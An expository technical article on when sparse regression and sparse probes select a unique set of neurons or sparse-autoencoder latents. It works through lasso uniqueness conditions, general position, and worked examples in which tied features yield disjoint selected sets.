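# Identifiability of features selected by sparse regression and probing in neural networks

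## What sparse regression selects, and three things "identified" can mean

Sparse regression and sparse probing are statistical methods for finding the few components of a neural network whose activity predicts a labelled property of the input. Given a thousand texts, some in French, such a method can search thousands of components of a language model and return a short list whose activity separates the French texts from the rest. Interpretability researchers use these lists to decide which components to describe in words, monitor or switch off. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions allow it only one possible value. People who say that a method has "identified" a model's French features may mean this or something much stronger.

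### Neurons, latents and the activation matrix

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use "neuron" only for a single number in the activations just after the nonlinear function in a layer's multi-layer perceptron, the block that processes each token separately. The smallest model they studied has 12,288 neurons and the largest has 524,288.

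Suppose a researcher wants to find which neurons signal that a text is French. They run n texts through the model and record one number per neuron for each text, such as the neuron's average activation over the tokens. These numbers form the activation matrix X, with one row per text and one column per candidate feature (here, a neuron). A vector y holds the labels, 1 for French and 0 for anything else. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict y from X. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the columns, and the weights, or coefficients, form a vector β.

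How the researcher fills in the table limits what a probe can find. Gurnee and colleagues note that averaging activations over a whole text makes a neuron for French nouns hard to tell from one for French verbs, since both raise the average on French text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) record activations only at the last token, when the model has seen the whole text.

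The columns need not be neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers therefore often turn to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. In its basic form an SAE takes an activation vector h and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this latent contributes to the reconstruction. Put the latents' activations in the columns of X and the French task goes through as before, only with a wider table: Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with roughly 16,000 to one million latents and trained their probes on at most 1,024 texts.

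French is a useful example because a model is unlikely to have just one feature for it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes French-specific latents for verb endings, affixes and basic function words in earlier and middle layers, and latents for phrase boundaries, syntactic relations and discourse markers in deeper layers. Any of these could help a probe predict the label.

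### The lasso and the hard limit

With more columns than rows, ordinary least squares has infinitely many solutions. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, recalls how bad this is for interpretation: there is always some variable with a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative coefficient in another. The lasso adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients. It chooses β to minimise

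½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁,

where the first term is half the sum of squared prediction errors, ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (the L1 norm), and λ is a positive number that the researcher sets. The selected set consists of the candidate features with non-zero coefficients. Statisticians also call it the support or the active set.

The penalty produces exact zeros because it rises at the same rate at every coefficient size, even right next to zero. Suppose X has a single column x of length one, and let c be its inner product with y. Moving the coefficient away from zero, in the direction of c, at first reduces the error term at a rate of |c| and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. If |c| is no larger than λ, the move never lowers the total, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. If |c| is larger, the coefficient grows until the error falls only as fast as the penalty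 rises, which happens at an absolute value of |c| − λ. With λ = 1, a column with c = 0.8 gets a coefficient of 0 and a column with c = 3 gets a coefficient of 2. A penalty on squared coefficients has a slope of zero at zero, so even a weakly related column gets a small nonzero coefficient. When X has many columns, the same comparison applies to each column's inner product with the residual, the part of y that the fit leaves unexplained.

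Labels such as French or not French usually call for logistic regression, which predicts a probability. Write uᵢ for the weighted sum that the probe computes for text i. The probability of French is then 1/(1 + e^(−uᵢ)), and the fit minimises

Σᵢ [−yᵢuᵢ + log(1 + e^(uᵢ))] + λ‖β‖₁.

The formulas here omit the intercept, a constant that fitting software normally adds. Zeros arise for the same reason as before, except that the label minus the predicted probability replaces the residual.

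Kantamneni and colleagues train this kind of probe on SAE latents. They first keep the k latents whose mean activation differs most between the two classes, mostly with k = 16 or k = 128, and then fit the penalised regression on those. A latent that the filter drops cannot be selected, even if it would have been useful in combination with others. Any conclusion drawn from a selected set is relative to the columns that were in X.

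A k-sparse probe replaces the lasso's penalty with a hard limit of at most k nonzero coefficients. The researcher therefore sets the number of features directly rather than through the strength of the penalty. The limit does not shrink the nonzero coefficients, but it turns the fit into a search over all subsets of k columns, which is computationally hard in general. Gurnee and colleagues solve this problem to proven optimality for small k and use faster approximations for larger k. One older shortcut in the probing literature combines the two approaches by fitting an L1-penalised probe and keeping the k features with the largest coefficients.

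The two rules can select different features from the same data. Suppose latent A has activation 0.1 on every French text and zero elsewhere, while latent B has activation 1 on French speeches and latent C has activation 1 on all other French texts. Using A alone requires a coefficient of 10. Using B and C requires two coefficients of 1, for a total of 2, so the lasso with a small λ selects B and C. A hard limit of one feature selects A. If the researcher rescales A to a maximum of 1, the lasso also selects A. The lasso's selection therefore depends on the units of the columns, which published pipelines standardise in different ways. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) converts activations to z-scores before fitting an L1-penalised logistic regression. It describes the fitted coefficients as biased and sensitive to the number of features, and ranks latents by their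 median position over several fits. *ESSI* (2026), which works with image concepts, rescales each feature to a maximum of 1 and looks for the smallest number of features k, up to 64, at which the probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe trained on every feature.

### Uniqueness, support recovery and causal use

The fitting problem has a unique solution when exactly one β minimises the objective for the given X, y and λ. Any correct solver then returns the same selected set. Two identical columns can make the solution non-unique. If the lasso gives them a combined coefficient of 1, it can put the whole coefficient on either column or split it between them without changing the predictions or the penalty.

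Support recovery means that the selected set equals the set of columns that generated the label y. Statisticians test methods for this by simulating labels from columns they have chosen. For a real label such as "French", the generating set is seldom known, and it may not exist among the columns, since the label came from people's judgments about the texts and not from the latents.

Causal use is the claim that changing the feature inside the network changes the network's output. Researchers test it by ablation (setting the feature's activation to zero or to an average value) or by steering (adding a multiple of the feature's direction). *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated the top two latents for each of several languages, and the model's prediction error rose much more on text in the matching language than on other text.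 *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses a fuller test. It tests whether activating a set of features improves the behaviour, whether suppressing the set damages it, and whether the same edits to matched random features have neither effect.

A unique lasso solution can select the wrong columns. Suppose x₁, x₂ and w have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the label is y = x₁ + x₂. The label is a graded score here to keep the arithmetic short; x₁ might track French function words and x₂ French verb endings. The lasso can choose from x₁, x₂ and a third column, x₃ = (2x₁ + 2x₂ + w)/3, which also has length one. Because x₃ overlaps with both x₁ and x₂, its inner product with y is 4/3, while theirs is 1 each. At λ = ½ the lasso has exactly one solution, which puts a coefficient of 5/6 on x₃ and zero on x₁ and x₂. The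 lasso selects x₃ alone for λ from 1/3 up to 4/3 and all three columns for positive λ below 1/3, and no positive λ makes it select just x₁ and x₂.

Recovery does depend on uniqueness, at least loosely. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that looking for the true sparse code, the representation that an SAE tries to compute, presupposes that there is only one. Similarly, if several feature sets minimise the regression objective, a solver returns the generating set only by luck.

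Recovering the right set of features also doesn't show that the network uses them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a small example. A network's activation has two coordinates that always have the same value, and the output equals the second coordinate. A probe fitted only to the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly with a slope of 1, which suggests that raising this coordinate by one unit would raise the output by one unit. The true effect is zero, because the output depends only on the second coordinate. If a researcher computes a label from the first coordinate, a regression of the label on that coordinate selects exactly the feature that generated it, but editing the feature still doesn't change the output.

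The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws these distinctions slightly differently, grading claims about features on six levels. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, that some decoder can read the property from the activations, while causal claims are near the top and require an intervention. The survey uses "identification" to mean recovering the feature directions themselves from samples of activations. For an SAE, this concerns whether X has the right columns, and if it doesn't, choosing among them can't fix the problem.

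### Four views of the selected set

The literature contains four views of what a selected set amounts to.

- The set is unique: Tibshirani shows that the lasso has a single solution when the columns are in general position, meaning that they avoid certain exact geometric coincidences, and that columns drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one.
- The set is one of several: Tibshirani also shows that when columns are discrete, or when someone has processed continuous measurements, different solvers can return different sets from the same data.
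- The set locates features that the model represents: Gurnee and colleagues hold that a probe restricted to very few neurons has little room to memorise incidental correlations, so its success is good evidence of where a property resides.
- Only interventions show use: Guo and colleagues argue that scores computed from activations and outputs on natural prompts do not in general determine what an edit to a feature would do.

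The first two views come from one author and do not contradict each other, because they concern different matrices. Which one applies in practice depends on whether the recorded activations of neurons and SAE latents behave like draws from a continuous distribution or contain the repeated values and exact dependencies that allow several solutions.

The disagreement over representation is harder to settle. Kantamneni and colleagues stress that nobody has a ground truth for the concepts a language model uses, so a selected set can't be checked against one. Gurnee and colleagues address this with corroborating evidence for individual neurons, including ablations, and concede that probing by itself offers limited insight into causation. Guo and colleagues accept observational scores as a way to find candidates. The dispute is over how much a researcher may conclude about the network before editing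 anything in it. Uniqueness does not settle this, because it depends only on X, y and λ, which don't include the computation that follows the recorded activations.

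## The case that the selected set is unique

When candidate features outnumber texts, some nonzero combination of the columns of X adds up to zero, and adding its weights to any coefficient vector leaves every prediction unchanged. This is enough to produce a second solution in ordinary least squares, but a second lasso solution must match the first in both predictions and penalty. Tibshirani works out how special the columns must be for that to happen, and his result is the best argument for treating a selected set as a property of the data rather than of the software that found it.

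### All solutions share one fit and one L1 norm

Suppose β⁽¹⁾ and β⁽²⁾ both minimise the lasso objective at the same λ > 0, and let m be the minimum. Write u = Xβ⁽¹⁾ and v = Xβ⁽²⁾ for their fitted values, the predictions for the texts in X. The midpoint of the two coefficient vectors has fitted value (u + v)/2, and expanding the square gives

½‖y − (u + v)/2‖² = ½(½‖y − u‖² + ½‖y − v‖²) − ⅛‖u − v‖².

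The midpoint's error is therefore the average of the two errors minus ⅛‖u − v‖². The midpoint's L1 norm is at most the average of the two L1 norms, by the triangle inequality. So the objective at the midpoint is at most m − ⅛‖u − v‖². The objective can't be lower than m, so u = v.

Both solutions then have the same error. Their totals are equal as well, so their penalties must be equal, and dividing by λ shows that they have the same L1 norm. The midpoint also reaches m, as does every other point on the segment between the two solutions. The lasso therefore has either one solution or infinitely many. (A k-sparse probe escapes this argument, because the midpoint of two vectors with k nonzero coefficients each can have up to 2k, which the hard limit forbids.)

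When the lasso has several solutions, they are guaranteed to share the same fit only on the texts in X. Ali and Tibshirani (2019), in *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, point out that different solutions can give very different predictions for a new example. Two probes for French could therefore disagree on a new text even if they agree on every training text.

### The features that can have a nonzero coefficient

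Let β̂ be a solution and r = y − Xβ̂ its residual. A small increase in coefficient i changes the error term at a rate of −Xᵢᵀr, where Xᵢᵀr is the inner product of column i with the residual. The penalty changes at a rate of λ or −λ, depending on whether the coefficient moves away from zero or towards it. At a minimum no such move can lower the total, so

- Xᵢᵀr = λ if β̂ᵢ > 0,
- Xᵢᵀr = −λ if β̂ᵢ < 0,
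- |Xᵢᵀr| ≤ λ if β̂ᵢ = 0.

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for the lasso, and they are both necessary and sufficient for a minimum. The error term is smooth and convex, and the penalty is a sum of separate terms, one per coefficient, so if changing any single coefficient can't lower the objective, changing several at once can't either.

Since all solutions have the same fit, they also have the same residual, and each Xᵢᵀr is the same for all of them. Tibshirani collects the features that reach the limit in the equicorrelation set,

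E = {i : |Xᵢᵀr| = λ},

and records their signs, sᵢ = sign(Xᵢᵀr). The name comes from standardised data, where the members of E have equal, and maximal, absolute correlation with the residual. Any feature outside E has a zero coefficient in every solution. A feature inside E can have a nonzero coefficient only with the sign sᵢ, so two lasso solutions never attach opposite signs to the same feature, as two least-squares solutions can. The only thing that can still vary is how the solutions divide the weight among the members of E.

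Let X_E be the matrix that keeps only the columns in E. The KKT conditions for these columns are

X_Eᵀ(y − X_E β̂_E) = λs.

If the columns of X_E are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then X_EᵀX_E has an inverse and exactly one vector satisfies the equation:

β̂_E = (X_EᵀX_E)⁻¹(X_Eᵀy − λs).

The solution is unique. The term in y is the least-squares fit on the columns in E, and the term in λs is the shrinkage. At most n columns of length n can be linearly independent, so a unique solution of this form selects at most n features, even from a million latents.

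In the earlier example, where y = x₁ + x₂ and x₃ = (2x₁ + 2x₂ + w)/3, E contains only x₃ at λ = 1/2, and the formula gives it a coefficient of 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6. At λ = 1/6, E contains all three columns, each with a coefficient of 1/2. At exactly λ = 1/3, E also contains all three, but x₁ and x₂ have coefficients of zero, so the selected set can be smaller than E even when the solution is unique.

### How a dependence inside E becomes an affine relation

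A researcher learns E only after solving the problem, so a condition on E is somewhat circular, as Tibshirani concedes. He removes the circularity by asking what a dependence among the columns in E would imply about those columns.

Suppose the columns in E are dependent. Then one of them is a weighted sum of the others:

Xᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼXⱼ, with j running over the other members of E.

Multiply both sides by sᵢ. Since sⱼ² = 1, the equation becomes

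sᵢXᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ(sⱼXⱼ), where aⱼ = sᵢsⱼcⱼ.

Now take the inner product of both sides with r. Every signed column sⱼXⱼ in E has inner product λ with r, so the left side gives λ and the right side gives λ times the sum of the aⱼ. Dividing by λ leaves

Σⱼ aⱼ = 1.

A weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 is an affine combination. The affine combinations of two points fill the line through them, and those of three points (not on one line) fill a plane. Such a line or plane need not pass through the origin, whereas the set of all weighted sums always does. The signed columns in E all lie on the flat surface of vectors whose inner product with r is λ. This surface misses the origin, so a weighted sum of points on it stays on it only if the weights add up to 1.

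Most linear dependences fail this test. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and x₃ = x₁ + x₂, the two weights are each 1 or −1 whatever the signs, so they add up to 2, 0 or −2, never 1. The three columns therefore cannot all be in E, and any two of them are independent. Gallier and Quaintance (2025), in *Solving the Elastic Net and Lasso Regression Problems*, ran this case with eight-entry columns and λ = 0.1, and obtained coefficients of 0.034, 0 and 1.1384 on the first, second and third columns. A column that is the average of two others is a greater threat to uniqueness, because its weights of ½ and ½ add up to 1.

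### General position and continuous data

Tibshirani's condition, that the columns of X are in general position, rules out all such relations. The columns are in general position if, for every k < n, no k-dimensional affine subspace of ℝⁿ contains more than k + 1 of the vectors ±X₁, …, ±X_p, counting at most one from each pair ±Xᵢ. An affine subspace is a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that need not pass through the origin. So no two of these signed columns coincide, no three lie on one line, no four on one plane, and so on up to dimension n − 1.

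General position makes the columns in E independent. A dependence among n + 1 or fewer of them would place one signed column in the affine span of the others, a flat of dimension at most n − 1, which general position forbids. E therefore cannot have more than n members, because any n + 1 columns in n-dimensional space are dependent. So when the columns are in general position, the lasso has exactly one solution for every y and every λ > 0.

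The definition depends on the word "affine", but the version of the paper that Tibshirani published in 2013 omits it from the main clause, which refers only to a k-dimensional "subspace". If this is read as a subspace through the origin, the condition is too weak. Two identical columns lie on one line through the origin, and the condition allows a line to contain two. A column that is the average of two others lies with them on a plane through the origin, and the condition allows a plane to contain three. A matrix with either arrangement would therefore meet the condition, yet can produce several lasso solutions. The intended meaning is clear because the restatement that follows in the published text uses the affine span, and the preprint includes "affine" in both places.

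General position is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Gallier and Quaintance give an example with columns x₁, x₂, 2x₁ − 3x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. The first column is the average of the other three, so the matrix isn't in general position. The lasso solution is still unique because only the last two columns are in E, and they are independent. Their coefficients are 0.1714 and 0.8264.

Random data with a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one. The affine span of any k + 1 signed columns, with k < n, has dimension at most k, so it has zero volume in n-dimensional space, just as a line has zero area in a plane. If another column has a continuous distribution given the others, it lies in that span with probability zero. There are finitely many ways to choose the columns and their signs, so the probability that this happens for any choice is also zero.

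The argument doesn't limit the number of columns, so the result holds when features outnumber texts by any factor. It also allows features to be correlated. "Continuous" here means that the np entries of X have a joint density, and two neurons with a correlation of 0.999 can satisfy that. The labels can be anything, since the condition concerns only X. This condition is much weaker than those used to prove support recovery, which Ali and Tibshirani describe as more stringent.

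Chrétien and Darses (2011), in *On the Uniform Generic Uniqueness of the LASSO Estimator*, also give a condition on X alone, but theirs compares pairs of possible selected sets. They show that it holds with probability one when the entries of X are independent and have a density. Activations from the same text are not independent, so Tibshirani's version suits neural networks better. His proof is also safer, because Chrétien and Darses state the KKT conditions with |Xᵢᵀr| strictly below λ for every zero coefficient. This leaves out features that are in E but not selected, which are the features through which a second solution can arise.

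### Logistic probes, intercepts and standardised columns

Tibshirani extends the result to any loss f(Xβ) that is differentiable and strictly convex in the fitted values. Strict convexity means that f at the midpoint of two different points is below the average of its values at those points. Logistic loss qualifies because the slope of log(1 + e^u) keeps rising with u. As before, the midpoint argument then shows that all solutions have the same fit and the same L1 norm.

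For an L1-penalised logistic probe, labels minus predicted probabilities again take the place of the residual r. The affine step still holds because it uses only the fact that all signed columns in E have the same inner product with one fixed vector. The closed form is lost because the predicted probabilities are a nonlinear function of β, so the equations have no explicit solution. But if the columns in E are linearly independent, different coefficients on them always give different fits, so the loss is strictly convex in those coefficients and has a single minimum. The probe is therefore unique with probability one when the data are continuous.

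The penalty also ensures that logistic regression has a solution for any λ > 0. Without the penalty, if some β perfectly separates French texts from the rest, scaling β up always lowers the loss, so the coefficients grow without bound. Such a β always exists when there are more features than texts and the texts are in general position.

The intercept, which normally carries no penalty, puts a column of ones into the model, and that column is certainly not a draw from a continuous distribution. Gallier and Quaintance treat this case directly for squared error. Two different solutions would have coefficients that differ by some vector δ and intercepts that differ by some number η, with

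Σₖ δₖXₖ + η1 = 0 and Σₖ sₖδₖ = 0,

where 1 is the column of ones and k runs over E. The column of ones takes part in the dependence but not in the condition on the weights, because fitting an intercept forces the residuals to add up to zero. Labels minus predicted probabilities also add up to zero in a logistic fit with an intercept, so the same two equations hold there. The column of ones adds one dimension to the region that a continuous column must avoid. That region still has zero volume as long as the dependence involves no more than n penalised columns, and the only cost is that the largest possible selected set shrinks from n to n − 1.

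Ali and Tibshirani prove that, for squared error, uniqueness still holds with probability one after centring each column, scaling each to length one, or both. Centring moves the columns into a space of dimension n − 1, where they still have a continuous distribution. Scaling moves them onto a sphere, and a flat of lower dimension meets the sphere in a set of zero area. Ali and Tibshirani state these corollaries for X and y with a joint density, though they remark that their main theorem holds for every y when the penalty is like the lasso's.

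### When independence is also necessary

The solution is unique if the features in E are linearly independent. Tibshirani shows that the converse also holds for almost every y, meaning all label vectors outside a set of zero volume in ℝⁿ.

The argument starts from the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For a given E and s, each of its coefficients on E is a linear function of y plus a constant. The labels that make any one coefficient zero therefore form a hyperplane, and there are only finitely many combinations of E, s and coefficient. So for almost every y, every feature in E has a nonzero coefficient in this solution.

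Suppose that the columns in E are dependent, so that X_E b = 0 for some nonzero vector b. Taking the inner product with r gives λ Σᵢ sᵢbᵢ = 0. Adding a small multiple of b to the solution therefore changes neither the fit nor the L1 norm, provided that no coefficient changes sign. Since none of the coefficients is zero, every sufficiently small multiple of b meets this condition, and the lasso has infinitely many solutions.

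The exceptions occur at boundaries. Let a and b now be orthogonal columns of length one, let c = (a + b)/2, and set λ = ½. For the label y = 1.5a + 0.5b, all three columns are in E and they are dependent. Yet the solution is unique, with a coefficient of 1 on a and 0 on b and c, because any positive coefficient on b or c would add some of b to the fit, and no other positive coefficient could cancel it. If the label is instead y = 1.5a + 0.6b, the solution is no longer unique, because coefficients of 1 on a and 0.1 on b do exactly as well as 0.9 on a and 0.2 on c.

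The "almost every y" condition restricts the result for probes because vectors of 0 and 1 labels form a finite set, which has zero volume. In principle, all of them could be exceptions. Statisticians have since found a necessary and sufficient condition for the solution to be unique for every y.

### Whether activations meet the condition

None of these papers is about neural networks. Applying their results to activations is an inference, which for ordinary neurons is plausible but unproven.

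Activations never have a continuous distribution, because there are finitely many texts of a given length and a trained network assigns each one a fixed vector. The theorem applies more naturally if the texts are fixed and the weights are random. Researchers normally draw the initial weights from a continuous distribution, and with a smooth nonlinear function such as GELU, each activation varies smoothly with the weights. For three neurons' columns to lie on one line across 1,000 distinct texts, the weights would have to satisfy 999 exact equations. The least demanding coincidence, n + 1 columns on one hyperplane, still requires one exact equation, and ordinary training does not optimize for it. So smooth neuron activations are plausibly in general position unless the architecture forces an affine relation among them. Storing activations in 16 bits weakens the argument a little because it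 puts every entry on a finite grid, but an exact coincidence remains unlikely for columns with hundreds of distinct rows. The argument does not cover ReLU neurons or SAE latents, which are exactly zero on many texts.

The solution is still unique when texts are repeated, although the identical rows can take X out of general position. If only 900 of 1,000 texts are distinct, all columns lie in a 900-dimensional subspace of ℝ¹⁰⁰⁰, and X is no longer in general position once it has more than 901 columns. But all copies of a text get the same prediction, so the researcher can merge them into one row and add up their losses. The merged loss is a strictly convex function of 900 fitted values, and the merged columns, with 900 entries each, are in general position if the activations on distinct texts are. The theorem then applies to the smaller problem. Repetition lowers the largest possible selected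 set from 1,000 to 900 and creates no tie between columns.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) does tie columns together. It takes an activation vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and bias to each entry. Suppose the researcher uses the entries as candidate features before the gain and bias. Each row of X then adds up to zero, and so does the sum of all the columns. Averaging over tokens preserves this. (The division by the standard deviation also constrains each row, but through squares, which creates no linear relation between columns.)

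The linear dependence created by LayerNorm's centring gives every column the same weight. It can produce a second lasso solution only if E contains every column, with equal numbers of positive and negative signs, since Σᵢ sᵢbᵢ must be zero. With 768 columns, that means 384 of each. Even then, for almost every y, the smallest selected set would contain 767 features, because moving between tied solutions brings coefficients to zero one at a time. A fit that selects thirty features is far from this case, so the centring does not stop a sparse solution from being unique, although it does break the assumption that the entries of X have a joint density.

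A researcher can also check uniqueness after fitting by computing the residual r, listing the features with |Xᵢᵀr| = λ, and testing whether the rank of X_E, the matrix of those features' columns, equals the number of features listed. If it does, the solution is unique for that X, y and λ, regardless of where the columns came from. The check is vulnerable to numerical error because a solver stops close to the minimum, not exactly at it. The researcher therefore has to choose a tolerance for "equal to λ", and a feature just below the limit may or may not be listed depending on that choice.

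## How discrete and collinear features produce several selected sets

When the rank check fails, the columns in E are linearly dependent, and for almost every y the lasso has infinitely many solutions, which can have different selected sets. Tibshirani constructs an example with five rows and ten columns, in which the fourth column is the average of the second and third and y = −X₁ + X₂ + X₃. At λ = 1, one algorithm returned coefficients of −0.893, 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497 on the first four columns. Another returned −0.893, 0.869, 0.624 and 0. Both solutions are correct, so whether the fourth feature is selected depends on the algorithm.

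### The set of all solutions

Tibshirani's two solutions differ by a multiple of (0, ½, ½, −1). Because the fourth column is the average of the second and third, moving weight from it to them in equal parts leaves every prediction unchanged. In general, if β̂ is one solution, every other solution is β̂ + b for some b that is zero outside E and satisfies

X_E b_E = 0 and sᵢ(β̂ᵢ + bᵢ) ≥ 0 for all i in E.

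The equation preserves the predictions, and the inequalities stop any coefficient from crossing zero. Every such b has Σᵢ sᵢbᵢ = 0, so the coefficients' absolute values always have the same sum, and the L1 norm needs no separate condition. Because all solutions have the same L1 norm, no coefficient can grow without limit, and the solutions form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. The polytope may be a single point, a line segment, a polygon or a higher-dimensional shape. *Maximal Solutions of Sparse Analysis Regularization* (2017) proves the same for L1 penalties on linear combinations of the coefficients.

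No two solutions give a feature coefficients of opposite signs, so averaging two solutions never cancels a coefficient. The average is also a solution, and it selects every feature that either one selects.

### Four latents and two disjoint answers

Two solutions can have no selected feature in common. Suppose a dataset contains four French texts: a European speech, a Canadian speech, a European novel and a Canadian novel. Latent 1 fires on the speeches, latent 2 on the novels, latent 3 on the European texts and latent 4 on the Canadian ones. Each has activation 1 when it fires, and none fires on any other text. On the four French texts the columns are

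x₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1), x₃ = (1, 0, 1, 0), x₄ = (0, 1, 0, 1).

The label is 1 on the French texts and 0 elsewhere, λ = 1, and there is no intercept. The lasso solutions are

(t, t, ½ − t, ½ − t) for every t from 0 to ½.

On each French text, exactly one of latents 1 and 2 fires, and so does exactly one of latents 3 and 4. The prediction is therefore t + (½ − t) = ½, which leaves a residual of ½. Each latent fires on two French texts, so its inner product with the residual is 1, which equals λ. All four latents are in E with positive signs, and the KKT conditions hold. There are no other solutions, because the only linear dependence among the columns is x₁ + x₂ = x₃ + x₄. The objective is 1.5 along the whole segment, with ½ from the errors and 1 from the penalty.

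At t = ½ the selected set is {1, 2}, and at t = 0 it is {3, 4}. A researcher who got {1, 2} would conclude that the model's French features divide the language by genre, while one who got {3, 4} would conclude that they divide it by region. Coordinate descent, a standard algorithm that updates one coefficient at a time, can return either set. Starting from zero and visiting the latents in order, it sets the coefficients of latents 1 and 2 to ½. Latents 3 and 4 then have inner products of exactly 1 with the residual, so their coefficients stay at zero. With the columns in reverse order, the same program returns {3, 4}.

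The tie remains under most changes to the set-up. With an intercept and 100 negative texts, the intercept is 0.02 and the solutions are (t, t, 0.48 − t, 0.48 − t). In an L1-penalised logistic probe with λ = ½ and no intercept, the solutions are (t, t, ln 3 − t, ln 3 − t), where ln 3 is about 1.10. A k-sparse probe with k = 2 and squared error has exactly two optima, because x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄ both equal the label. Even a solver that proves its answer optimal, like the one Gurnee and colleagues use for small k, would report one pair without indicating that the other is also optimal.

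### The largest and smallest selected sets

A researcher could try to avoid the arbitrariness by fixing a rule for choosing among the solutions. One such rule picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For almost every y, this solution selects all of E, so it has the largest selected set. In the French example, the rule gives t = ¼ and selects all four latents. Tibshirani's version of LARS, an algorithm that traces the lasso solution as λ falls, computes this solution. Earlier versions assumed that the columns in E are always independent, which Tibshirani points out can lead to errors. His version drops that assumption.

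The elastic net gives a similar result. It adds a second penalty, (λ₂/2)Σβᵢ², which makes the solution unique for any X when λ₂ is positive. For the four latents, every coefficient becomes 1/(4 + λ₂), which approaches ¼ as λ₂ approaches zero. The solution is unique only because the squared penalty is lowest when the weight is spread evenly, which adds no evidence about French.

The opposite rule is to select as few features as possible. There is always a solution whose selected columns are linearly independent. Starting from any solution whose selected columns are dependent, one can move the coefficients along the dependence until at least one reaches zero, which removes that feature without changing the predictions or the L1 norm. Repeating this leaves independent columns, and therefore at most n features. Tibshirani extends the argument to logistic and other strictly convex losses. He also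 corrects the common misquotation that every lasso solution has at most n nonzero coefficients. If X consists of p copies of one column, a lasso solution can give all p of them nonzero coefficients, however small n is.

This rule is harder to apply because it requires finding a dependence at every step, and standard solvers don't reliably end at a solution with independent columns. It also doesn't settle the choice, because {1, 2} and {3, 4} both satisfy it. For almost every y, each possible selected set corresponds to one face of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge, a side or the whole polytope. In the French example, the polytope is a segment, and its two ends and interior give three selected sets. Ten separate copies of the example, each with its own texts and latents, would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest sets and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 selected sets in all.

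*Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (Tibshirani and Taylor, 2011) proves that for almost every y, the columns of every possible selected set span the same subspace. Outside an exceptional set of labels with zero volume, a selected set remains possible when y changes slightly. The fit then changes by the projection of the change in y onto the span of the selected columns. Since the fit is unique, this projection must be the same for every possible selected set. If the spans are the same, a researcher who cannot say which latents matter can still name the subspace they span.

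The French label belongs to the exceptional set. Latents 1 and 2 span the patterns (a, a, b, b), latents 3 and 4 span (a, b, a, b), and these two planes share only the multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1). If the label of the European speech changes slightly, to 1.1, the theorem applies again. The solutions then run from (0.525, 0.475, 0.05, 0) to (0.05, 0, 0.525, 0.475), so the solution is still not unique, but the smallest selected sets, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, now span the same three-dimensional space. Probes mostly use labels of 0 and 1, though, and binary labels with binary features readily produce the exact coincidences that "almost every y" excludes.

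### Uniqueness for every label

The rank check applies to one y at a time. Schneider and Ewald (2017), in *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator*, give a condition on X that is necessary and sufficient for uniqueness at every y. For any vector z with n entries, Xᵀz lists the inner product of each feature with z. The row space of X is the set of all such lists. When every coefficient has the same penalty, the condition is that

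no vector in the row space has all its entries between −1 and 1 and more than rank(X) of them equal to 1 or −1.

Suppose such a vector Xᵀz exists. The features whose entries in Xᵀz are 1 or −1 outnumber the rank, so their columns are linearly dependent. Give each of these features a nonzero coefficient with the sign of its entry, set all other coefficients to zero, and let y = Xβ + λz. The residual is λz, so the KKT conditions hold and β is a solution. Because the coefficients on the dependent columns are all nonzero, a small enough shift along the dependence keeps their signs and gives another solution.

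For the converse, suppose that some y has several solutions. Dividing its residual by λ gives a z for which the features in E have entries of 1 or −1, and the columns of these features are dependent. If E has no more members than the rank, some direction is orthogonal to all of its columns but not to every column of X. Moving z in that direction does not change the entries for E and eventually brings another feature's entry to 1 or −1. Repeating this step makes the number of features with such entries exceed the rank.

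In the French example the rank is 3 and the row space contains (1, 1, 1, 1), so the condition fails. It holds, surprisingly, for a matrix with two identical columns:

X = [1 1 2 0; 0 0 1 3], where the semicolon separates the rows.

Schneider and Ewald prove that general position is not necessary for uniqueness at every y. Gallier and Quaintance's earlier counterexample concerned only a single y. In Schneider and Ewald's example, vectors in the row space have the form (a, a, 2a + b, 3b). If all entries lie between −1 and 1, then b is at most ⅓ in absolute value and a is at most ⅔. The entries for the two identical features therefore never reach 1 or −1, so the lasso never selects either feature, and the duplication does not produce multiple solutions.

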